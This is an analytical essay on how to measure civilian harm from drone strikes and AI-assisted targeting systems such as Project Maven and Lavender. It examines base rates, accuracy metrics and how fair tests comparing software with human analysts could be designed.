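By 2013 American officials had spent years describing drone strikes as surgical. John Brennan, then a senior White House adviser, said in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" in the previous ten months. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in February 2013 that civilian casualties from drones were typically in the single digits each year. Three months later President Obama said that any strike required near-certainty that it would not kill or injure civilians. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) collect these statements in *Rethinking the Drone War* and argue that such claims confuse a precise weapon with a whole process for protecting civilians.

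Larry Lewis compared drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, where the military kept records of both. His study for the Joint Staff covered the year from mid-2010 to mid-2011. It remains classified except for an executive summary from June 2013, and the blog Geographical Imaginations quotes the summary's opening paragraph. Lewis found that drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties per incident as strikes by crewed aircraft, but were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties per engagement.

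Since an incident is an engagement that harmed civilians, the average toll of an engagement depends on both findings:

casualties per engagement = share of engagements that harm civilians × casualties in each harmful engagement

Suppose, hypothetically, that crewed aircraft harm civilians in 5 of 1,000 engagements and drones in 50 of 1,000, with four casualties each time. Crewed aircraft then cause 20 casualties and drones cause 200. The drone total is higher because drone strikes harm civilians ten times as often, not because each harmful strike causes more casualties.

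Many newspapers reported instead that drones killed ten times more civilians. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that a higher likelihood of harm is different from a higher death toll. Carpenter then took the similar casualties per incident to mean that drones and crewed aircraft had harmed similar numbers of people in total. A reader corrected this in the comments by explaining the difference between the likelihood of harm and the casualties per incident.

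Drones probably harmed fewer civilians in total than crewed aircraft. They released about 5 to 6 percent of the weapons aircraft used in Afghanistan that year, according to Geographical Imaginations. If they also carried out 5 to 6 percent of the engagements, and each was ten times as likely to harm civilians as one by a crewed aircraft, drones would have caused 35 to 39 percent of the incidents and crewed aircraft the rest.

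The published ratio is consistent with very different rates of civilian harm. Drones might have harmed civilians in 1 percent of engagements and jets in 0.1 percent, or drones in 50 percent and jets in 5 percent. Lewis and Vavrichek found that about 13 percent of drone strikes in Pakistan from 2010 onwards killed civilians, and they describe the rates there as significantly higher than in Afghanistan. They caution that the two countries' figures may not be comparable. If the figures are comparable, drones in Afghanistan harmed civilians in fewer than 13 percent of engagements and jets in fewer than about 1.3 percent.

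### Why the drones did worse

Lewis reconstructed the drone operations that had harmed civilians and looked for recurring causes. The first cause he gives in his 2014 paper is the weak training of drone crews and imagery analysts, who had not learned enough about recognising everyday behaviour, telling civilians from combatants, or waiting when they could.

The way the military organised drone strikes made this worse. The people who flew the drone, interpreted its video and asked for the strike often worked in different places, so what one of them knew might never reach the others. In some cases someone had information that would have stopped the attack, as when analysts spotted children in the Uruzgan convoy.

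Crews also knew too little about what was happening around the target. They tended to use small weapons to limit collateral damage, but these sometimes failed to kill the target with the first shot. The crew then fired again, by which time people might have come to help the wounded. Anyone testing the missile's blast would have counted its small size as a benefit to civilians, even though in these cases it contributed to their deaths.

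None of these problems was a fault in the camera or the missile, and the Pentagon could have fixed at least the training. In an article quoted by Geographical Imaginations, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then led the Center for Civilians in Conflict, explain that extra training competed with the demand for more drones and more operations. Drone strikes in Afghanistan were rising sharply during the year Lewis studied, so the tenfold gap may be partly due to the force growing faster than it could train its crews.

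Lewis's explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap, because he drew these causes from strikes that had gone wrong. Poorly trained crews presumably also carried out many strikes that harmed no civilians. To show that training caused the gap, he would need to know how often better-trained crews harmed civilians on similar missions. He may have had that information, but the public documents don't include it.

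### Different aircraft, different missions

In another post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter pointed out that outsiders could not check how Lewis had defined a civilian or analysed his data. Readers suggested that some Air Force officers had strong incentives to discredit drones in favour of fighter jets, but this seems a weak objection to a study for the Joint Staff, which serves all branches of the military. Their more serious objection was that drones and crewed aircraft might have been doing different jobs.

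Jets often supported troops who were already fighting, whereas a drone could follow a suspect for days and strike based on what its crew had seen. This difference could distort the comparison in either direction. Pilots supporting troops under fire have little time to look for civilians, which would make crewed aircraft look worse. But if commanders used drones mainly to hunt insurgents near their homes, drones would look worse.

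Suppose that one kind of mission is five times as likely as another to harm civilians, and that it makes up 80 percent of drone engagements but only 20 percent of engagements by crewed aircraft. Mission type alone would then make drones harm civilians 2.3 times as often, leaving a factor of about four unexplained. For mission type to explain the whole tenfold gap, the dangerous missions would have to be more than ten times as dangerous as the others, and their share of drone engagements more than ten times their share of crewed ones. That would be an extreme split in missions, although several smaller differences could together produce the same gap.

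A drone can also keep filming after a strike, while a jet has to leave, so investigators may have found a larger share of the drones' mistakes than of the jets'.

On the other hand, the gap might be larger than the study found. Geographical Imaginations notes that drones often guide attacks by conventional aircraft. In Uruzgan, a few months before the period Lewis studied, a drone crew misidentified the convoy, but helicopters fired the missiles. Records sorted by the aircraft that fired would count this as harm by a crewed aircraft. If similar cases occurred during Lewis's year, counting them against drones would make the drones' record worse.

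The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of engagements and incidents for each type of aircraft, broken down by mission and by whether a drone guided the attack. The most convincing comparison would use requests for air support that went to whichever aircraft was closest, because whether a drone or a jet responded would then have been a matter of chance, much as in a randomised trial.

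Even without those figures, the study is good evidence that precise technology does not protect civilians by itself. The drones had better surveillance and could use small, accurate missiles, but they still did worse at avoiding civilian harm in the military's own records.

### The low counts in Pakistan

Michael W. Lewis, a law professor at Ohio Northern University, reached the opposite conclusion using data from Pakistan. In *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?*, published two months after the executive summary, he cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation whose estimates of civilian deaths were usually the highest available. By its count, about 65 drone strikes between January 2012 and July 2013 killed at least 308 people, only four of them civilians. Lewis thought no other weapon could match this.

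The four civilians were about 1.3 percent of the 308 dead. If each of them died in a separate strike, 6 percent of the strikes killed a civilian, which is still low. But the professor had no equivalent figure for crewed aircraft attacking the same kinds of targets, so the numbers don't show that drones were better. He had also picked an unusually good period. Lewis and Vavrichek calculated how the risk changed over the campaign, using data from the Bureau and from the New America Foundation, an American think tank.

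| Period | Strikes that killed civilians, Bureau data | Strikes that killed civilians, New America data |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008–2009 | 34% | 32% |
| 2010–2013 | 13% | 14% |

In the New America column, people of unknown status count as civilians, as international law requires in cases of doubt. Over the whole campaign, counting them this way raises the share of strikes that killed civilians from 9 percent to 20 percent.

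The law professor could fairly answer that a weapon should be judged by how well forces use it now, not by their early mistakes. But the improvement doesn't show that the drone itself protected civilians, because drones carried out the strikes in all three periods. He gives much of the credit to a change in procedure. Crews began to attack vehicles on isolated roads instead of family compounds, which spared many relatives and neighbours. He acknowledges that this also made misidentification more likely, though he thinks longer surveillance reduced the risk.

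The change may also have made mistakes harder to find, because people killed in a car are more likely to all be men. US officials reportedly counted men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence showed they were not. This could explain some of the fall in recorded civilian deaths, but probably not most of it, because the monitoring groups didn't use the American rule.

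Comparing whole campaigns is even less reliable. In 2016 the Obama administration estimated that its strikes outside war zones had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants and at least 2,372 combatants, according to CSIS's *The New White House Drone Report*. Drones carried out most of those strikes. By official figures, the strikes killed 59 times as many civilians per strike as the air campaign in Iraq and Syria, which relied mainly on crewed aircraft.

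A 2016 analysis on Just Security, a law and policy website, showed how much such comparisons depend on the sources and units used. At the time, the Pentagon acknowledged 55 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars had counted 1,595, 29 times as many. A widely read article claiming that drones killed more civilians than pilots did had also compared individual bombs on one side with whole strikes, which can involve several missiles, on the other. When the analysts used the same unit, the same years and more consistent sources, they found 33 percent more civilian casualties per strike in Iraq and Syria than in the drone strikes.

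That doesn't prove drones were safer either. Both campaigns used both kinds of aircraft, and a cruise missile launched from a ship killed 41 civilians in Yemen in 2009, who would be counted as drone deaths in a comparison of campaigns. Larry Lewis's study is stronger evidence than any of these because he compared aircraft fighting in the same country in the same year.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that applies artificial intelligence to targeting. It includes computer-vision algorithms trained on images and drone video to recognise objects such as vehicles. It also includes the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings video, radar, satellite images and other information together on one screen. Central Command staff were using the platform before the attack on the school in Minab.

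The Pentagon first hired Google to help with the algorithms. In 2018 more than 4,000 of the company's employees signed a letter of protest, according to Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026). Google withdrew that year and Palantir replaced it.

The software had reached the battlefield by then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, dates its arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. In Somalia it went to Baledogle, an airbase that housed American special forces. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

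### The strike near Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in northern Syria. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends from work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

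*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the analysis that The Intercept published, reports that Maven's part in the attack was revealed only in 2026, in Manson's book. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an NPR investigation, the military opened a second review but never released its results.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven worked as its designers intended and found a vehicle that people had overlooked. A test of how well Maven finds vehicles would count this as a success. The mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, and in the published account the commander decided to attack. But without Maven the three men would probably have driven past unnoticed. Software that finds more objects gives people more opportunities to misjudge them, so better detection can lead to more wrongful attacks even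 if people's judgement stays the same.

One strike can't show how often this happens. For that, Shabibi turned to Somalia, where Airwars has records of alleged American strikes since 2007.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows below contain his figures, and the others are derived from them.

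| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Approximate number of harmful strikes | 9 | 31 or more |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths per harmful strike | 2.8 | 2.5 or fewer |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike.

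The pattern resembles the one Larry Lewis found in Afghanistan. A harmful strike killed about as many people as before, but a larger share of strikes harmed somebody. That share differed by a factor of about 1.4 in Somalia, compared with ten in Afghanistan.

An increase of that size could easily be chance. If the true risk never changed and the 40 harmful strikes fell at random among all 217, a split at least as uneven as 9 of 64 and 31 of 153 would happen about one time in three. That probability comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance.

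"More than 1 in 5" could mean somewhat more than 31 strikes, but even 38, just under 1 in 4, would not make the result statistically significant by the usual standard. With 31, the 95 percent interval for the change in risk runs from a fall of about a quarter to almost a tripling. The data are therefore consistent with Maven having made each strike anything from somewhat safer to far more dangerous. If the real risks were 14 and 20 percent, detecting the difference reliably would require nearly 600 strikes in each period.

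These calculations assume that strikes are independent, which isn't quite true when several hit the same area in one operation. Allowing for that would weaken the evidence further. Death counts don't strengthen it either, because a single strike can kill many people and change the total considerably.

### Looser rules at the same time

The number of strikes grew from 64 to 153, which chance doesn't explain but a change of policy might. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders there had needed near-certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Shabibi describes these changes and accepts that they contributed to the rise in deaths.

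Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and a larger share of harmful ones, and both occurred. The rules could account for the whole increase, but they could also hide a benefit from Maven. If the new rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 30 percent, and the actual share was 20 percent, then the software would have prevented a third of the harmful strikes that would otherwise have occurred. The published figures neither support nor exclude this possibility.

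Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, Shabibi's "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules. Comparing only those strikes with the ones after December 2017 would be better than his comparison because the rules would be similar on both sides, though the number of earlier strikes would be very small. Another check would be to look at a country where the rules loosened but Maven was absent, since the software could not have caused any rise in harm there.

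Maven could also have increased the number of strikes, because it is meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks. In that case, the extra strikes would be part of its effect on civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians would have had to fall from 14 percent to about 6 percent to keep the number of harmful strikes at nine. But the policy change explains the extra strikes equally well, and the available data can't separate the two.

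### Which strikes used the software?

The Somalia analysis compares time periods rather than strikes made with and without artificial intelligence. Shabibi could not identify which strikes had involved Maven, since even the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. He calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role under these conditions.

Because the strikes Maven helped with aren't labeled, the published totals are consistent with the software being either dangerous or perfectly safe. As an invented example, suppose that Maven helped with 50 of the 153 later strikes. If the other 103 went wrong as often as strikes had before, about 14 of them harmed civilians. The remaining 17 harmful strikes would then be among Maven's 50, a failure rate of about a third. But if none of Maven's strikes harmed anyone, 30 percent of the others must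 have gone wrong, which is possible under looser rules.

The military may not have the missing information either. A US official said publicly that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in 2024, and the military later accepted that one of those strikes had probably killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. But when journalists asked about individual strikes, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is literally true, declassifying the records would not be enough, because nobody recorded which strikes used AI.

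The strike count is also uncertain, because the analysis covers alleged American strikes and some of them may not have been American. *Back Again* (2023), a paper from the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, counts 329 likely American strikes in Airwars' data, after excluding claims that Airwars thought unfounded. US Africa Command had claimed only 245 of them. The other 84 might have been undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or attacks by another country.

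The death counts support the same conclusion. Shabibi's minimums total 104 civilians killed in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for almost 19 years, counting only strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out. Shabibi's total presumably includes deaths from strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement. If such strikes were more common in one period than the other, they would distort the comparison.

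Using official figures would not improve the comparison. In early 2020, Africa Command still acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, both from a single strike in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). By that count, harmful strikes went from 0 in 64 to 1 in 153.

Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct for Somalia, so advocates can't cite these four years as a success. A Palantir spokesperson told him that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures. The headline that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced AI is accurate about the timing, though many readers will take it as a claim about the cause.

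Maven's first models were crude and often failed to recognise objects in unfamiliar terrain, so a comparison that ends in 2019 is weak evidence about the software of 2026. The same limit applies to any favourable evidence from those years. Newer evidence is getting harder to collect because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. American forces have carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

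A decisive study would need a log of each strike that records the type of target, the rules in force, and whether the software found the target, only helped to follow it, or played no part. Independent investigators could then examine strikes made with and without Maven in the same months, applying equal scrutiny to both.

The United States may soon have very few strikes made without the Maven software to compare with those that used it. The Pentagon gave Maven long-term status in 2026 to secure its funding and spread its use across the military, and Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran.

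## Test scores and performance in combat

If almost every American strike now uses Maven, tests outside combat may become the main way to compare its software with people. Developers usually report an accuracy figure, such as 90 or 99 percent. A system with such a score can still raise mostly false alarms in war, where real targets may be far rarer than in the test.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

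The base rate is the share of all observed objects that really are targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended. The Defense Science Board rounded this ratio to 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The base rate was therefore about 0.02 percent.

Suppose a system recognised all nine missiles and misclassified only 0.1 percent of the 41,000 friendly flights as missiles. It would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but 41 of the 50 missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft.

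share of alerts that are wrong = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + real targets found)

The same system would look very different in other settings. The first and last rows below are invented.

| Setting | Friendly flights | Missiles | False alarms | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| Heavy missile attack | 41,000 | 900 | 41 | 4% |

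Planners had expected heavy missile attacks in Iraq, according to Brookings. For at least half of its alerts in 2003 to be real, the system could have misclassified no more than about 1 flight in 4,600.

Patriot's actual rate of 1 shootdown in 20,500 flights is far lower than the 0.1 percent in the example, but it excludes any misclassifications that crews rejected.

Low base rates cause the same problem for people. A sentry who wrongly suspects one innocent passer-by in 1,000 will mostly stop innocent people if fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by are attackers. The calculation shows that a test score means little unless we also know how many non-targets there are, but it isn't a reason to prefer soldiers to machines.

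### Patriot's tests before and after the shootdowns

Tests had revealed classification faults in Patriot well before 2003, but the Army assumed, without checking, that crews would catch them. Hawley adds that developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that send no identification signal. The Army could have tested its assumption by showing crews friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled and counting how many of the errors they caught.

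After the war, the Army developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. It also tried a larger command post, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser, because two people in a van could no longer be expected to run an engagement. A unit trained for the trial from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006.

In the trial, friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent", and so were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or mismatched radar tracks and lost network connections. Hawley gives no counts, so we can't tell whether the new software was better than the old.

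The trial may not have been enough to settle that question. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, so a mistake could have come from the software, the poorly prepared crew, or both. Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" from Congress's auditors for a trial that meets the testing requirement but from which people learn little about the weapon. When crews struggle, planners often make the events easier, and he saw a lot of this during the Patriot trial.

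An Army assessment concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided. But the request to release it mostly left out the problems with crews, and Hawley's team came under enormous pressure to approve it and leave the repairs for later. This was partly because, although program managers had to submit a plan for fixing faulty equipment, the Army's evaluators had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

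Hawley took part in the trial and had long argued for more attention to crews, so his account is not neutral. His point about training could also count in the software's favor, since the software might have looked better with a better-trained crew. But the Army could not reasonably cite such a trial as proof that it had solved the problem.

### The Scuds of 1991

Combat results can be as misleading as test results. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they had engaged, but estimates of their success rate soon fell.

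| Source | Claimed or supported success rate |
|---|---|
| President Bush, February 1991 | 98% |
| Army, first estimate | 80% over Saudi Arabia, 50% over Israel |
| Army, revised estimate in 1992 | 70% over Saudi Arabia, 40% over Israel |
| General Accounting Office, 1992 | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |

The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, thought the data could not show how well Patriot had performed. It did not conclude that the system had failed in the other 91 percent, since Patriots may have destroyed more warheads without leaving good evidence.

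Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was harsher. He and a colleague studied television footage of the engagements and found almost no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead. Patriot's defenders replied that ordinary video cameras were too slow to capture two missiles meeting at such speeds. That objection is reasonable for the moment of interception, but weaker for footage of Scuds that flew past the Patriots and exploded on the ground.

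The figures also depended on what counted as a success. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. Iraq's Scuds tended to break apart as they fell, so a Patriot could hit a piece of one and leave the warhead intact.

The evidence from 2003 is much better because other sensors observed most of the engagements, according to the Defense Science Board. But the missiles Patriot faced that year were relatively slow and did not break up, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it performed in 1991.

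### What an accuracy figure counts

To test software that recognises targets in images, developers collect pictures or video and have people label the objects in them. They train the software on most of this material, then run it on the held-back remainder and compare its answers with the labels. The software gives each object a confidence score, and the developers choose how high that score must be before the software reports a target.

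Testers can summarise the results in several ways. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Accepting reports with lower confidence scores usually raises recall and reduces precision. Accuracy strictly means the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly, but officials and journalists often use the word for any of these measures.

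Accuracy in the strict sense, the share of objects classified correctly, can be almost meaningless when targets are rare. In Iraq, a system that never reported a missile would have been more than 99.9 percent accurate and would have let all nine missiles through.

Maven's early results can look very different depending on the measure used. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

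Both figures could be true. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 53 percent of its 170 reports are wrong. The two figures may also describe different places or versions of the software, since neither account explains how its figure was measured.

Software that produces many false alarms can still be useful if someone has time to discard them. Special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, but during one later raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer missed. False alarms matter more when people work quickly. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

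Another weakness of held-back images is that they usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they tend to show the same kinds of places, taken with the same cameras. A good score on them shows that the software can handle images like those it was trained on.

### Other sensors, snow and disguise

In an American trial that an Air Force general disclosed in 2021, experimental targeting software became much less accurate when the images changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Its accuracy fell to about 25 percent with data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles.

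The software still reported 90 percent confidence. This worried Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the trial, more than the low accuracy did, and he blamed the training data. A 90 percent confidence score is useful to an operator only if about nine in ten reports with that score are correct. In this trial, the high scores would have encouraged people to check the reports less, even though many were wrong.

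The result is more a warning than a measurement, because Simpson did not say how many images the test used or exactly what counted as accurate. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered accuracy.

Armed forces often struggle to collect varied images. They have plenty of pictures from overhead but few of an enemy's missiles from the side or close up. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones. If testers use the same kind of artificial images, the software may pass a test with the same gaps as its training data. Arthur Holland Michel, a United Nations researcher quoted by Brookings, expects real battlefields always to vary more than the data used to build and test these systems.

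*Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites Bloomberg's figures for the best-known comparison of Maven with people. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, which presumably makes tanks harder for people to recognise too.

These figures show that Maven was worse than soldiers at recognising tanks, but not that it would have caused more wrongful attacks. That depends on how often Maven and the soldiers each mistook something else for a tank. In an invented example, 100 tanks stand among 9,900 other vehicles, and soldiers wrongly mark 1 percent of those other vehicles as tanks, while the software wrongly marks 0.2 percent.

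| | Soldiers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found | 84 | 60 |
| Other vehicles marked as tanks | 99 | 20 |
| Share of marked vehicles that are not tanks | 54% | 25% |

Here the software misses more tanks but would endanger far fewer tractors and lorries. With different false alarm rates, it could just as easily do worse on both measures.

An enemy can also change the images on purpose. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unseen. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

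A human guard would surely have noticed a moving cardboard box. But people fall for other tricks. In 1999, NATO pilots bombed decoy tanks that Serbian forces had set up in Kosovo. A fair test of deception would include tricks designed to fool people as well as those designed to fool software.

### Lavender's 10 percent

Lavender is an Israeli system that recommends people as targets. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), it ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Israel says a person must always approve an attack and has compared the system to a glorified spreadsheet.

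In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked as militants were marked wrongly. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said staff had found this error rate early in the Gaza war by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point. If the error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 had little or no connection to a militant group.

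This figure is in one respect more useful than Maven's 60 percent, because it measures the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged and so already reflects how common militants were in the data. But it holds only for the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. The officers said that the army moved the cut-off during the war, and a lower one would flag more people with weak evidence against them.

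The 10 percent figure also depends on the checkers being right. They worked from intelligence files, which may have contained some of the same mistakes as Lavender's data. They checked whether a man belonged to an armed group, and a correct answer doesn't establish that he was a lawful target or that he was the person in the building when the bomb fell. The figure also doesn't include relatives and neighbours killed in attacks on correctly identified men.

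Showing that Lavender was better or worse than people would require the same check on lists that analysts drew up by hand, which the magazine did not report. Lavender would have halved the error rate if the analysts' lists were wrong 20 percent of the time, but doubled it if they were wrong 5 percent of the time.

### Maven in 2026

AI has improved a lot since these tests, so none of the figures above is a good estimate for software in late 2026. Recent accounts of Maven focus more on speed than on mistakes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

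CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of people's judgement, but gives no error rate to support this. The staffing figures are impressive, and needing fewer people for the same work may free staff to check targets more carefully, but it may equally let a commander attack ten times as many places with the same amount of checking for each.

Some of Maven's builders make a stronger claim. One told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot that caused a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another wrote that the ten Afghan civilians whom an American drone killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Either could be right about the single case. But Kraus reports no test of the software on those scenes, and a program that would have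 prevented one mistake might still make others.

Shelby Pierson, a former director of analysis at the American agency that interprets satellite images, makes a more careful case for automation in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Pierson considers computer vision mature technology and says analysts treat it as merely advisory even where it outperforms people working alone. The paper gives no accuracy figures, but it explains why targeting is harder than ordinary image analysis. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing a target may need to tell a Russian T-72 from a T-90.

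Pierson wants targeting models checked across different sensors, conditions and times, and notes that examples of non-targets often matter as much as examples of targets. The models also go out of date as enemies modify their equipment and try new disguises. But the Pentagon's approval process tends to keep software at the approved version, so the choice is often between an outdated model and an update that nobody has fully tested.

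Pierson complains that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. This may well be true, since the analysts' error rates are rarely known. Giving the AI and the analysts the same test would answer the complaint.

### People and machines on the same cases

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a small test of this kind from the Brazilian Air Force, in which four analysts and an AI system answered the same ten questions. Three analysts got all ten right, while the fourth analyst and the AI each got eight. The AI took about 7 minutes, and the analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes.

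Giving everyone the same questions and timing the answers was sensible. But the questions covered military doctrine, so the result is not evidence about recognising targets. With only ten questions, the score is also imprecise. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from 44 to 97 percent.

A test of target recognition could work in a similar way on an exercise ground. Testers would set out tanks, decoys, tractors, ambulances and people, and film them from drones at different heights, in different weather and with different sensors. Because the testers placed everything, they would know the correct answers without relying on another analyst's labels. The site should be new to both the software and the participants.

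They would then assign the recordings at random to people working alone, software working alone, and people working with the software. All three groups would get the same background information and time to decide. The third group is essential because of automation bias, and because a good program helps only if people use it. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help. Excluding that flight from the results would overstate the assistant's value in service.

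Most of the objects in a test should be non-targets, as they would be in war. For software working alone, testers can instead measure misses and false alarms separately, then calculate what would happen at a realistic base rate, as in the table for Iraq. This works if the software's answer for one image doesn't depend on the images before it.

Packing many targets into a short test is much less reliable for people than for machines, because people get bored. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard, and his colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching images of luggage missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An hour-long test with busy screens would therefore overstate how well a crew would do when watching an almost empty sky all night.

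The participants' training matters just as much. Hawley wants testers to confirm beforehand that crews have reached the level the trial requires. A machine would look better when compared with poorly trained people than with hand-picked experts. The fairest choice is probably to test both crews trained to the standard the army actually maintains and a better-trained group.

Before the test, the testers should commit to one version of the software and one confidence score at which it reports a target. Otherwise its developers could try several settings and publish only the best result. The results should give misses and false alarms separately for each kind of weather and sensor, because an average could hide very poor performance in snow. A separate team should try to fool both the people and the software. After each major update, the testers could repeat the comparison with recordings they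 had kept secret.

Even a test like this would leave out some of what makes war difficult. Nobody in it fears for their life, so people probably perform better than they would in battle. The machine probably does too, because no enemy has had months to study its software and find weaknesses. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Still, such a test could show whether a particular machine recognises particular targets better than trained people do, and an army could run it without firing at anyone.

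### Cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the American body best placed to oversee such tests, has become much smaller. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. It checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. *Weapon Systems Testing*, a 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, shows how the testing office shrank.

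| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in 2024 | 173 in 2025 |

A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites the same audit but gives the original number of posts as 126. By either figure, the office lost about half or more of its civilian posts, even after the partial recovery.

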